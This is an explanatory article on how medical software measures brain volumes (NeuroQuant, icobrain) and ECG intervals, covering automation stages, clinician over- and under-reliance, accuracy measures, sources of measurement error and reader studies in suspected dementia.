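# Software that measures brain volumes and ECG intervals, and who weighs the result in diagnosis

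## What measuring software does, and the terms used to describe it

Measuring software turns raw patient data, such as a brain scan or a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, into numbers that a clinician uses in diagnosis. It makes up a large part of the artificial intelligence now on sale for medical use. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medical devices. Quantitative image analysis was the most common application, although its share has fallen recently.

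In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman's memory has worsened over the past year. Her doctor orders an MRI scan, and software measures the volume of her hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is needed to form new memories and tends to shrink early in Alzheimer's disease. The volume is at the 4th percentile for her age and sex. The doctor is also considering donepezil, a dementia drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and so takes an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The machine prints a QTc of 480 milliseconds. QTc is the QT interval corrected for heart rate. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex, the sharp spike as the main pumping chambers are about to contract, to the end of the T wave, the lower bump as they recover. A long QTc is associated with a higher risk of a dangerous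 heart rhythm, and 480 is above the usual upper limit for women.

Each number can have several causes, so neither is a diagnosis. A reference percentile is the share of healthy people of the same age and sex whose measurement is lower than the patient's, so four in every hundred healthy women of 74 have a smaller hippocampus than hers. *Charting brain growth and aging at high spatial precision* (2022) traces the method to the growth charts that paediatricians use, which have the same limit. A low centile for height shows that a child is short for her age, but not why. A small hippocampus is consistent with Alzheimer's disease, some other dementias and long-standing epilepsy, and some people have had a small one all their lives. The patient's QTc could have been lengthened by a drug she already takes, a low potassium level or an inherited disorder, or the software may have placed the end of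 the T wave too late.

### Four stages of a clinical task

The usual way of sorting such devices comes from engineering research on how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system may automate all four to different degrees.

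Lyell, Coiera and colleagues (2021), in *How Machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, applied this model to 49 medical devices that use machine learning (algorithms that learn from data). At the acquisition stage, a device collects data or makes them easier to read but doesn't interpret them. SubtleMR, for instance, removes noise from MRI scans and sharpens them, and the radiologist interprets them. At the analysis stage, a device produces new information from the raw data, as icobrain does when it computes the volumes of brain structures. At the decision stage, the output answers the clinical question. AI-ECG Platform, for example, reports whether the patient has an arrhythmia or a heart attack. An implantable defibrillator reaches the action stage because it delivers a shock when it detects a lethal rhythm.

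For measuring software, the important boundary is between analysis and decision selection. An analysis-stage device derives new information, such as a measurement, from raw data and gives no diagnosis, while a decision-stage device outputs an answer to the clinical question. Lyell and colleagues illustrate the difference with two outputs that a machine can derive from the same ECG. The duration of the QRS complex in milliseconds is new information that may inform a diagnosis, whereas a statement that the patient has atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, is a decision. The boundary is easy to cross in practice. An ECG machine that prints "480 ms" is reporting a measurement, but if it adds "prolonged QT", it has started to interpret.

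Lyell and colleagues also cite evidence that people's performance suffers more when automation fails at the decision stage than at the analysis stage, perhaps because they lose track of the situation as the machine takes over more of the task. That would make measurement the safer kind of help. But specialists dispute the evidence for such predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another human-factors researcher, agreed with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where results depend on more than human information processing. The four stages are a sound way to classify a device's output but a weaker guide to what a clinician will do with it.

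### Who has to confirm the output

A device's stage leaves open how much checking falls to the clinician. Lyell and colleagues treated this as a separate question and sorted the devices into three levels of autonomy, going by the instructions in the FDA's approval documents:

- An assistive device is one whose label requires the clinician to confirm its output or to make the decision. Clinician and machine cover some of the same ground twice.
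- A device that provides autonomous information supplies output that the clinician may use without an instruction to confirm it first. Some programs that measure the heart's ejection fraction, the share of blood that a chamber expels with each beat, belong here.
- A device that provides an autonomous decision supplies the decision itself, and the clinician or the device can act on it. IDx-DR checks for diabetic eye disease in primary care, and its result is the basis for sending the patient to a specialist.

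Devices at the same stage can differ in autonomy. Quantib ND and icobrain compute brain volumes from scans, so both belong to the analysis stage. Lyell and colleagues classed Quantib ND as assistive and icobrain as autonomous information, because they found that only Quantib ND's indications limit reliance on the software or reserve the decision to the clinician. Devices at the decision stage differ too. Profound AI is assistive because it marks suspicious spots on breast scans for the radiologist to confirm or dismiss, whereas IDx-DR needs no such confirmation. Assistive devices made up about half of Lyell and colleagues' sample, and about half of the 104 later devices in *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025).

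These levels describe how manufacturers intend their software to be used. A hurried clinician who copies an assistive program's percentile into the notes without checking it is using the program as if it were autonomous, whatever the label requires. European law has the same problem. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that the rules use intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives one, although the software's actual influence depends on how people use it.

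### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, so that the user repeats the machine's errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine finding. Suppose the 74-year-old woman moved in the scanner and the software left out part of her hippocampus. A radiologist who reported shrinkage because the volume was at the 4th percentile, without checking the outline on the image, would be making a commission error. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not report it. For example, the radiologist might overlook a small stroke because a table of volumes would not list it.

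*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that measured both effects. In it, 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated computer system. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the system gave no alerts, in some it correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and in the rest it flagged a safe drug but not the dangerous one. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with incorrect alerts. They withheld a safe drug in 7% of cases without alerts and 64% with incorrect alerts. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check the built-in drug reference.

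The participants were students, and an alert is closer to a decision than to a measurement, so the percentages do not apply to a radiologist reading a volume report. But correct alerts prevented most of the omissions in the experiment, so telling clinicians to ignore machines is not a solution to automation bias.

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called neglect of automation "disuse" and over-reliance on it "misuse". A radiologist who judges the woman's temporal lobes normal by eye and disregards a correct 4th-percentile result is under-relying on the software.

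Both faults appear in current research on clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found over-reliance or a related bias described in ten of 57 studies. It also found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the system too little. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, one participant described reviewers who accept the machine's finding over their own assessment. The interviews also included accounts of clinicians who resist algorithms that work, because they want the right answer to come from their own knowledge. Whether a clinician who overrides a device is being careful or stubborn depends on how often the device is right in such cases and how often the clinician is.

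### Measures of accuracy

Four of the common measures come from one table of counts. In an invented example, a memory clinic sees 200 patients, 80 of whom turn out to have Alzheimer's disease, and treats a hippocampal volume below the 5th percentile as a positive result.

| | Alzheimer's disease | No Alzheimer's disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| 5th percentile or above | 32 | 108 | 140 |
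| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 48 of 80, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 108 of 120, or 90%. A clinician, however, starts with the result and has to infer whether the patient has the disease. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 48 of 60 or 80%, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 108 of 140 or 77%.

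Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. If the clinic applied the same cut-off to 200 people from the general population, of whom 10 had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would find 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag 19 of the other 190. Only 6 of the 25 positive results, or 24%, would be correct. Specificity also depends on who is in the comparison group. By definition, 5% of healthy people fall below the 5th percentile, so a cut-off at that point has a specificity of 95% among them. The specificity in the table is lower because people without Alzheimer's disease in a memory clinic are often not healthy, and some have other conditions that shrink the hippocampus.

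Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. Raising it to the 10th percentile would catch more of the 80 patients but also flag more of the 120. Products for the same condition can balance sensitivity and specificity very differently. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) lists a home test for diagnosing sleep apnoea with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87%, and a notification feature for the same disorder with 66% and 98.5%. The makers tested them on different people, so these figures can't be used to rank the two products, but makers have good reason to avoid false alarms in a feature that sends unprompted warnings.

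The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarizes a measurement's diagnostic performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the cut-off moves from one extreme to the other. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a more abnormal measurement than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Because AUC depends only on how the measurement ranks people, a program that overestimated every hippocampal volume by 20% would have the same AUC as a correct one. But a clinician who applied another program's cut-off in millilitres to those volumes would misclassify patients.

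### The choices behind a number

The software estimates the volume of a brain structure, such as the hippocampus, from a scan. It labels each point of the image with the structure it belongs to, a step known as segmentation, and adds up the points. The result depends on its developers' choices, including which scans the software learned from and where the hippocampus ends and the neighbouring tissue begins. Readers can overlook these choices because a volume in millilitres with a percentile looks like a direct measurement, such as body weight, whereas a radiologist's note of "mild hippocampal atrophy" is clearly an opinion that a colleague can dispute.

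Different choices give different volumes. Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry*, ran four commercial programs on the same scans of 47 patients with tremor. The mean combined volume of the two hippocampi was 9.3 mL with icobrain dm, 8.2 with Pixyl, 7.5 with Neurophet AQUA and 7.2 with mdbrain. The study had no independent standard for judging which was most accurate, and the vendors do not fully disclose their algorithms or training data. *Comparison of Inter-Method Agreement and Reliability for Automatic Brain Volumetry* (2024) also found consistent offsets between three other packages in most brain regions of 78 people under investigation for memory problems, although agreement was otherwise good.

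Percentiles would solve the problem if the programs differed only by a constant offset and each vendor measured its healthy reference group with its own program. Saltarelli and colleagues conclude that the programs largely preserve the ranking of patients, but their figures for the hippocampus only partly support this. The agreement coefficient for a single program was 0.49, where 1 is perfect. This type of coefficient already disregards constant offsets, so roughly half of the remaining variation in one program's readings came from something other than stable differences between patients. The coefficient for the average of all four programs was higher, at 0.79, but a clinic normally has only one program. *Qualitative and Quantitative Comparison of Hippocampal Volumetric Software Applications* (2022), which tested mostly research programs on 20 people, also found only moderate to low agreement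 on the quartile into which a person's hippocampal volume fell.

Vendors also choose the reference group with which a patient is compared. The ten companies in *Commercial volumetric MRI reporting tools in multiple sclerosis* (2022) used groups of 620 to about 8,000 people, and nine of the ten had pooled scans from several types of scanner. *Proof of principle for the clinical use of a CE-certified automatic imaging* (2022) explains that differences between scanners widen the spread of the reference values, so a patient with real shrinkage can fall within the normal range. *Generalizable MRI normative modelling to detect age-inappropriate neurodegeneration* (2025) reports that adjusting for the study each scan came from seems to remove most of the scanner effect in one large set of brain charts, though some may remain in single regions. To interpret a result at the 4th percentile, a clinician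 would need to know whether the vendor made such an adjustment.

If the 74-year-old woman's hospital replaced icobrain dm with mdbrain between two yearly visits, her hippocampal volume could appear to fall by more than a fifth on the follow-up scan, even if her brain had not changed. Saltarelli and colleagues therefore advise clinics to use the same program when they follow a patient over time.

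## NeuroQuant: how a brain volume and its percentile are produced

NeuroQuant automatically measures brain structures on MRI scans. The FDA (2006) cleared it in August 2006 for CorTechs Labs, a Californian company now called Cortechs.ai. Previously, a trained person measured the volume of the hippocampus by tracing its outline on slice after slice of the scan and adding up the areas, which took too long for routine use. *Science to Practice*, an article on bringing such measurements into dementia clinics, describes NeuroQuant as a commercial version of the algorithm in FreeSurfer, a program that many brain researchers use.

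### From scan to report

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's hospital runs NeuroQuant. The program needs a three-dimensional T1-weighted scan, a type of MRI on which white matter is bright, grey matter is darker and the fluid around the brain is almost black. The scan consists of voxels, small cubes that are often about 1 mm across. CorTechs described the next steps in a summary that the FDA (2024) published with the latest clearance.

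The program first corrects distortions that come from the scanner. The magnetic gradients that encode position are not perfectly even, which can stretch or squeeze part of the image and change the apparent volume of the tissue there. Uneven signal can also make the same tissue look brighter in one part of the head than another. After correcting both, the program finds the typical brightness of grey and white matter in the scan and adjusts for differences between scanners.

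Next it aligns the scan with an atlas, a standard map of the brain that gives the probability that each location belongs to each structure. The program can then label each voxel by its location and brightness. The summary gives no formula, but programs of this type commonly use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the atlas probability of a structure by how often that structure has the observed brightness. For example, the atlas might give a voxel at the edge of the hippocampus a 60% chance of being hippocampus and a 40% chance of being fluid. If the voxel is dark, and that level of darkness is three times as common in fluid, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for hippocampus and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for fluid. The probability that the voxel is fluid is then 1.2/1.8, or 67%. Voxels at an edge often contain some of both tissues, and a slight change in alignment or brightness can switch their labels.

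The volume of a brain structure is the number of voxels labelled as that structure multiplied by the volume of one voxel. If 3,000 voxels of 1 cubic millimetre are labelled "left hippocampus", the left hippocampus has a volume of 3.0 mL.

The program then converts the volume into a percentile by comparing it with a reference group. CorTechs Labs describes this group as several thousand people aged 3 to 100, balanced between the sexes, whose brains NeuroQuant also measured. A constant offset in its volumes therefore does not affect the percentile. Philips' product page *MR NeuroQuant* adds that the comparison accounts for age, sex and intracranial volume, the space inside the skull.

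NeuroQuant sends its results to the hospital's image archive as a report and a copy of the scan with each structure in its own colour. *Science to Practice* describes a report on age-related atrophy (loss of tissue) that gives the volume, percentage of intracranial volume and percentile for the hippocampus, the lateral ventricles (fluid spaces in the brain) and the ventricles' lower horns, which lie beside the hippocampus. A radiologist must review the output and usually forwards it to a neurologist. Once installed, the program needs no user interface, so the coloured scan is the radiologist's main chance to notice a bad outline. In June 2026 the company announced in *Cortechs.ai Collaborates with Microsoft to Bring AI-Powered Imaging Insights* that the results can also go directly into PowerScribe One, the software in which radiologists write their reports. This should reduce copying errors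 but could also make it easier to pass on a number without checking the outline it came from.

### What changed between versions

The FDA (2017) cleared a second version of NeuroQuant in September 2017 and a third in August 2024.

| | 2006 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | T1-weighted | T1-weighted, with optional FLAIR | T1-weighted, with optional FLAIR and T2*/SWI |
| Labelling | Probabilistic atlas | Atlas specific to age and sex | Atlas specific to age and sex, plus neural networks |
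| Measurements | Brain structures | Brain structures and lesions | Brain structures, lesions and traces of bleeding |

The 2017 version replaced the general atlas with one that varies with age and sex. Ventricles grow with age, so an atlas that suits a 30-year-old would give misleading probabilities around the hippocampus of a 74-year-old. The new version could also measure lesions on FLAIR scans, where many kinds of white matter damage appear bright.

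The 2024 version added neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, to the older probabilistic methods. The networks are static, so they do not keep learning from the scans of hospitals that use them. AuntMinnie's *Cortechs.ai gets FDA nod for NeuroQuant update* identifies this version as NeuroQuant 5.0 and links it to a new need to monitor patients on drugs that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. These drugs can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, and doctors check for both with MRI. T2* and SWI MRI scans show traces of blood as dark spots.

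Version 5 was still the latest generation in August 2026, when the company announced its European certification in *Cortechs.ai Expands European CE Marking Across AI Imaging Platform, Accelerating Global Growth* (2026). In the same month the FDA cleared NeuroQuant PET, which is listed in the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. NeuroQuant PET is a different kind of product. It measures amyloid on PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer, according to the company's announcement, *Cortechs.ai Announces FDA Clearance for NeuroQuant® PET* (2026).

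A new version of the software can change a patient's numbers, because a new labelling method may place the edge of the hippocampus slightly differently. The vendor then has to remeasure the reference group with the new method, and a clinic comparing scans from before and after the update should reprocess the old scan with the new version.

### How closely the software matches an expert

Developers usually test segmentation with the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two outlines of the same structure overlap. If A is the set of voxels that the software labels as hippocampus and B is the set that an expert labels, then

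Dice = 2 × (voxels in both A and B) / (voxels in A + voxels in B).

The Dice coefficient is 0 if the outlines do not overlap and 1, or 100%, if they are identical. A high coefficient does not guarantee a correct volume. If the software and the expert each label 3,000 voxels and agree on 2,550, the coefficient is 5,100/6,000, or 85%, although the two volumes are equal. If the software instead labels 2,700 voxels, all of them inside the expert's 3,000, the coefficient rises to 5,400/5,700, or about 95%, but the volume is now 10% too small.

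In the summary that the FDA (2017) published, CorTechs reported Dice coefficients of 80–90% for major subcortical structures (those deep in the brain), 75–85% for major regions of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and above 80% for lesions. The company also scanned the same people more than once, and the mean absolute difference in volume between repeat scans was 1–5% for major subcortical structures. The summary does not give the number of people in these tests or their ages.

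Experts are an imperfect standard too. In *Segmentation errors and intertest reliability in automated and manually traced hippocampal volumes*, three experienced technologists traced hippocampi by hand, and their volumes varied by more than 15%. The volumes from NeuroQuant and FreeSurfer varied by less than 3.7% across each patient's scans, even though some of that variation could have come from differences between scanners. The 3.7% figure is rough because each patient had only a few scans. The two programs also gave significantly different volumes, so at least one of them was consistently wrong.

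NeuroQuant's reproducibility was only moderate for asymmetry, the relative difference in volume between the left and right hippocampus. The technologists' reproducibility was excellent, apparently because each technologist made the same error on both sides. Asymmetry matters in choosing patients for surgery, but it is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, each with its own error.

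The 2024 clearance involved a separate test for each of the three neural networks. CorTechs trained the one that labels brain structures on 1,473 scans from more than 16 institutions and tested it on 30 patients aged 20 to 40. The main measure was the Dice coefficient, but the summary gives no score and states only that the network met its acceptance criteria in comparison with the previous version. People aged 20 to 40 seldom have the shrunken hippocampi and wide ventricles seen in memory clinics, so the test is weak evidence of the software's accuracy for a 74-year-old woman.

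The lesion network had an older test group, 63 patients aged 25 to 87, and reached a mean Dice coefficient of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The company had set the pass mark at 0.50. The score is lower than the 2017 figure of more than 80%, but the two tests used different scans, and small or scattered lesions lower a Dice score because many of their voxels lie at an edge. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether the software became better or worse.

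For traces of bleeding, CorTechs used the F1 score, which applies the Dice formula to detections: twice the number of correct detections, divided by the number of all detections plus the number of true spots of bleeding. The median across 117 patients was 0.60, above the pass mark of 0.51. A program that found 6 of a patient's 10 small bleeds and wrongly marked 4 other spots would score 0.60. Of the people whose scans CorTechs used to train and test this network, 87.8% were White, 2.9% Black and 1.5% Asian, although the summary describes the data as representing the diverse patient population of the United States.

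### From a small error to a different percentile

An error of a few per cent in a measured volume can have a large effect on its percentile. For example, if healthy people of the patient's age and sex have a mean hippocampal volume of 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and volumes are normally distributed, a patient with a volume of 83.6 is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, at the 5th percentile. An error of 3% is plausible for a program whose measurements differ by 1–5% on average between repeat scans.

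| Error in the measured volume | Volume | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 79.4 | 2nd |
| 3% too low | 81.1 | 3rd |
| None | 83.6 | 5th |
| 3% too high | 86.1 | 8th |
| 5% too high | 87.8 | 11th |

If a clinic treats everything below the 5th percentile as abnormal, a 3% error can put this patient above or below the cut-off. The 74-year-old woman's result at the 4th percentile could come from a true value anywhere between about the 2nd and the 7th. The same error moves the percentile even more in the middle of the range, shifting a volume of 100 from the 50th percentile to the 38th or the 62nd, but no doctor would act differently on those results. A clinician should therefore read a percentile close to a cut-off as a range.

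The same errors affect follow-up. Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues (2021), in *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools*, reviewed 17 products for dementia and found that those offering follow-up mostly subtracted one visit's result from the other's. The difference contains the errors of both scans. If the woman's hippocampus measured 3% smaller next year, much of that change might be the program's error rather than lost tissue.

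### Errors that a repeat scan can miss

Tests on repeat scans measure random error, but they don't detect an error that recurs every time, because the two results still agree. They also provide little information about patients who are harder to scan than the people tested.

A change of scanner can shift the brightness and geometry of the image, and the corrections at the start of the pipeline may not fully remove the effect. CorTechs supports scanners from all the major manufacturers but recommends its own scan settings for best results. icobrain, a competing program from the Belgian company icometrix, has stricter requirements for follow-up scans. According to its 2018 FDA file, it measures change over time with a separate pipeline, intended only for two scans from the same scanner with the same settings. The results are not comparable with those from the single-scan pipeline. A 2025 study,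 *Longitudinal automated brain volumetry versus expert visual assessment of atrophy progression*, still described the reliability of such software on routine follow-up scans as uncertain.

Movement during the scan blurs the edges between tissues and tends to make grey matter look smaller, so it can look like the shrinkage the doctor is looking for. Confused patients may find it harder to lie still, which makes this error more likely in the people for whom the measurement matters most. NeuroQuant automatically checks the contrast between tissues, the scan settings and the alignment with the atlas. A badly blurred scan might fail one of these checks, but none of them tests for movement directly.

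Head size is a third source of error. People with large heads tend to have large hippocampi, so programs adjust hippocampal volume for intracranial volume, the space inside the skull. If two women each have hippocampi totalling 6.5 mL, but one has an intracranial volume of 1,300 mL and the other 1,500 mL, the hippocampi take up 0.50% of the space in the first and 0.43% in the second. The correction needs an accurate estimate of intracranial volume, which is hard to get from a T1-weighted scan because fluid and bone both appear dark. Overestimating intracranial volume by 5% lowers the corrected hippocampal volume by almost 5%, enough to move the patient in the illustrative example from the 5th percentile to the 2nd.

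The percentile also depends on the reference group. *Charting brain morphology in international healthy and neurological populations* (2025) built reference charts from scans of 24,061 healthy Chinese volunteers. The developmental milestones in these charts peaked 1.2 to 8.9 years later than in European and North American populations. The same volume could therefore give a patient a different percentile if the vendor had recruited its reference group elsewhere. It is less clear how much this matters for the hippocampus in old age. Pemberton and colleagues cite limited evidence that average volumes of subcortical structures are reasonably interchangeable between reference groups, and call for studies of more ethnic groups and brain regions.

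### icobrain, and how far it disagrees with NeuroQuant

icobrain dm, the version of icobrain for dementia, follows the same broad sequence as NeuroQuant with different methods. *Diagnostic Performance of Automated MRI Volumetry by icobrain dm for Alzheimer’s Disease* describes version 4.4. To find the hippocampus, the program takes several example scans with labelled hippocampi, warps each to fit the patient's scan, gives each a rank by similarity and combines their labels into one probability map. It then refines the edge using the brightness of the voxels. The reference group consisted of 1,903 healthy people from public research collections.

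The study tested the program on scans from eight Belgian memory clinics. A combination of brain volumes separated 280 patients with Alzheimer's dementia from 90 healthy people with an AUC of 0.914, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 83.0%. Clinics face a harder task, because a doctor seldom needs software to distinguish a person with dementia from one with no complaints. Image quality may also have affected the comparison, because the scan slices averaged 1.92 mm thick in the patients with dementia and 1.00 mm in the healthy group. In a further analysis, sensitivity was lower when the slices were thick.

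icobrain dm produced results for every scan, including 67 on which FreeSurfer stopped. But a program that always returns a number can return bad ones. Among the 820 scans that both programs completed, the researchers rejected 71 outright after quality control, for reasons such as poor images or thick slices. They approved every volume in 88 of the 90 healthy people but in only 204 of the 280 patients with dementia, or 73%. They looked closely only at outlying results, so errors that produced an ordinary-looking volume could have escaped them.

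icobrain also reports volumes on an unusual scale. Its file at the FDA (2019) states that the program normalises hippocampal volumes for head size, and the Belgian study explains how. The program scales each brain to a template with an intracranial volume of 1,985 mL, far above the usual adult value of roughly 1,500 mL. Hippocampi totalling 7.0 mL in a head of 1,500 mL would therefore become 7.0 × 1,985/1,500, or 9.3 mL. That is the average that Saltarelli and colleagues obtained with icobrain dm, while three other programs gave 7.2 to 8.2 mL for the same patients. They treated all the figures as absolute volumes, but head-size scaling probably explains much of the gap. It would also explain why the other three programs found larger volumes in men than in women for most structures, whereas icobrain found no significant difference. Some of the apparent disagreement about individual patients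 may have the same cause.

Percentiles also vary between programs, even though they should remove such differences of scale. In *Brain Volumetry for Cognitive Decline* (2024), Slovak, Klumpp and colleagues ran NeuroQuant and icobrain dm on the same scans of 100 patients with a mean age of 72. The average hippocampal percentile was 48 with NeuroQuant and 37 with icobrain dm. For the lower horns of the lateral ventricles, the averages were 70 and 57.

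Which product made the patients look worse depended on the measure. Their hippocampal percentiles were lower with icobrain dm, which suggests more shrinkage. Their ventricular percentiles were higher with NeuroQuant, which also suggests more shrinkage, because fluid fills the space that lost tissue leaves. Slovak and colleagues suggest that differences in the reference groups and in segmentation may explain these results. Their conference abstract gives only averages, which could hide much larger disagreements about individual patients, and it compares neither product with a diagnosis. It does show that a clinic cannot transfer a cut-off such as the 5th percentile from one product to the other.

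### Published evidence on 17 products

A hospital choosing a product will want to know how it performs on patients like its own. Pemberton and colleagues identified 17 dementia products with US or European authorisation and looked for peer-reviewed studies of each, in a search that ended in March 2021. They divided the evidence into technical and clinical validation. Technical validation tests the measurement itself, for example by comparing it with hand tracing. In clinical validation, clinicians use the report or researchers compare it with clinicians' judgements.

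Eleven of the 17 companies had published some technical validation. Only four had published clinical validation in people with dementia or in memory clinics, and six had no qualifying publication. Pemberton and colleagues found no study of how any of the products fitted into radiologists' work or affected patients in routine use. The few clinical studies reported benefits, including better diagnostic accuracy and confidence among clinicians. NeuroQuant, the oldest of the products, had the most published evidence. Reference groups ranged from about 100 to about 8,000 people, and some companies declined to explain how they handled differences between scanners.

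All 17 products had been authorised for sale, but Pemberton and colleagues warn that authorisation does not guarantee diagnostic value. Twelve were less than three years old, so part of the gap may have been due to the time that studies take, and every company said it was planning more. The review is too old to describe the market in 2026, but it explains why few hospitals had adopted the software at the time. In a survey it cites of 193 European centres, 81.3% routinely used a visual scale for shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, while only 5.7% regularly used volumetric software.

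### What a low hippocampal volume can indicate

The woman's doctor could not identify the cause from a volume at the 4th percentile, even if the measurement were perfectly accurate. *The role of magnetic resonance imaging in the diagnosis and prognosis*, a review of MRI in dementia, discusses hippocampal changes in Alzheimer's disease, in frontotemporal dementia, which often begins with changes in behaviour or language, and in hippocampal sclerosis, a scarring that occurs in both epilepsy and dementia. The low volume is evidence that something has damaged the hippocampus, and it makes a purely psychological cause of her memory problems less likely.

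The other numbers in the report can narrow the possibilities. If her hippocampus has shrunk, the lower horn of the ventricle beside it has probably widened. A small hippocampus next to a horn of normal size suggests that the hippocampus was always small, or that the software outlined it wrongly. Wide ventricles also occur in normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that doctors can sometimes treat. According to the review, volumetry has helped to distinguish that condition from Alzheimer's disease. To decide among the remaining possibilities, the doctor needs the woman's history, memory tests, a look at the scan itself and sometimes a test for amyloid.

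One scan at 74 also doesn't show how fast the woman's brain has lost volume or how large it was at its peak. *Deviations in brain atrophy in cognitively normal adults* (Arrajj, 2026), a conference poster, reported on people whose thinking was normal at the outset. They were more likely to develop mild cognitive impairment, a stage that can precede dementia, within five years if their rate of volume loss was unusual for people with a similar peak brain size. The same rate of loss had different implications for people with different peak sizes.

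For the same reason, a normal percentile does not exclude disease. Suppose another woman's hippocampus was at the 90th percentile when she was 50 and is at the 40th now. On the scale of the illustrative example, its volume relative to healthy women her age has fallen from 112.8 to 97.5, a loss of about 14% beyond normal ageing, but the software would report it as unremarkable.

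## Reader studies of brain-volume reports in suspected dementia

A radiologist reading a brain-volume report usually has the scan on screen too, and must decide how much the numbers should change an opinion formed by eye. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without a tool, and compare the answers with a reference diagnosis that they treat as correct. To judge whether clinicians give the numbers the right weight, researchers also need to measure the accuracy of the software alone.

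### A study with all three results

In *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe*, Persson, Rhodius‐Meester and colleagues (2025) used NeuroQuant to measure brain volumes on scans of 366 patients from the memory clinic at Oslo University Hospital. The patients' mean age was 67.5. Of these patients, 201 had dementia, 86 had mild cognitive impairment and 79 had subjective cognitive decline, meaning they felt their memory or thinking had worsened but did not meet the criteria for impairment.

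Two experienced neuroradiologists graded shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe on the Scheltens scale, which runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) and reflects both the hippocampus and the width of the fluid space beside it. One neuroradiologist graded 190 scans from the images alone and the remaining 176 from the images plus NeuroQuant's hippocampal percentile. The second did the reverse, so each scan received one grade with the percentile and one without it, from different readers.

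The table gives the AUC for each comparison.

| Groups to separate | By eye | By eye, with percentile | Percentile alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia and subjective decline | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| The same, aged 65 or under | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| The same, over 65 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Mild impairment and subjective decline | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Dementia and mild impairment | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
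| Alzheimer's disease and other causes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The main comparison, in the top row, covers 280 of the patients. The rise from 0.76 to 0.79 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The percentile alone did significantly better than the neuroradiologists, whether they had seen it (p = 0.04) or not (p = 0.002).

This pattern suggests that the neuroradiologists relied too little on the software's percentile, which was the better predictor. If they had ranked the patients by the percentile alone, they would have reached 0.85. Their aided grades closed only about a third of the gap between their unaided result and the software's. Persson and colleagues suggest that the two readers were hard to influence because they had long experience of reading scans and much less experience of NeuroQuant.

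*Regional MRI volumetry using NeuroQuant versus visual rating scales*, a smaller study from the same clinic by Persson, Barca and colleagues, compared the two methods in 86 patients, 45 of them with dementia. Hippocampal volume separated the patients with and without dementia with an AUC of 0.80, against 0.69 for the visual grade. Combining the methods substantially improved the prediction only for the back of the brain, so a reader who already had the volume for the medial temporal lobe gained little from the visual grade.

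### Other explanations for the gap

The software could appear more accurate than it is if MRI had influenced the reference diagnosis. Two of the Oslo physicians re-diagnosed every patient from the clinical records, using criteria that do not include hippocampal volume or the visual grade. But the clinic had run NeuroQuant when assessing the patients, and the article does not describe hiding its results from the two physicians. A low percentile might have led them to diagnose dementia in a doubtful case. This probably had little effect on the main comparison, because the two groups differed clearly on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, averaging 23 and 29 points out of 30.

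The researchers counted patients as having Alzheimer's disease only if spinal fluid or a PET scan had shown amyloid. In the comparison by cause, the percentile's AUC was only 0.60, and the neuroradiologists performed at about chance with or without it. According to research that Persson and colleagues cite, 30–60% of people with Alzheimer's disease have no hippocampal shrinkage. Other diseases also shrink the hippocampus. The software's advantage was therefore mainly in separating people with dementia from people without it, and it is much less useful for telling whether a patient's dementia is due to Alzheimer's disease.

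The visual scale is a more serious problem. In their review of 17 products, Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues describe such scales as relatively coarse, with too little room at the top and bottom. A scale with only a few grades doesn't let a reader follow the percentile exactly.

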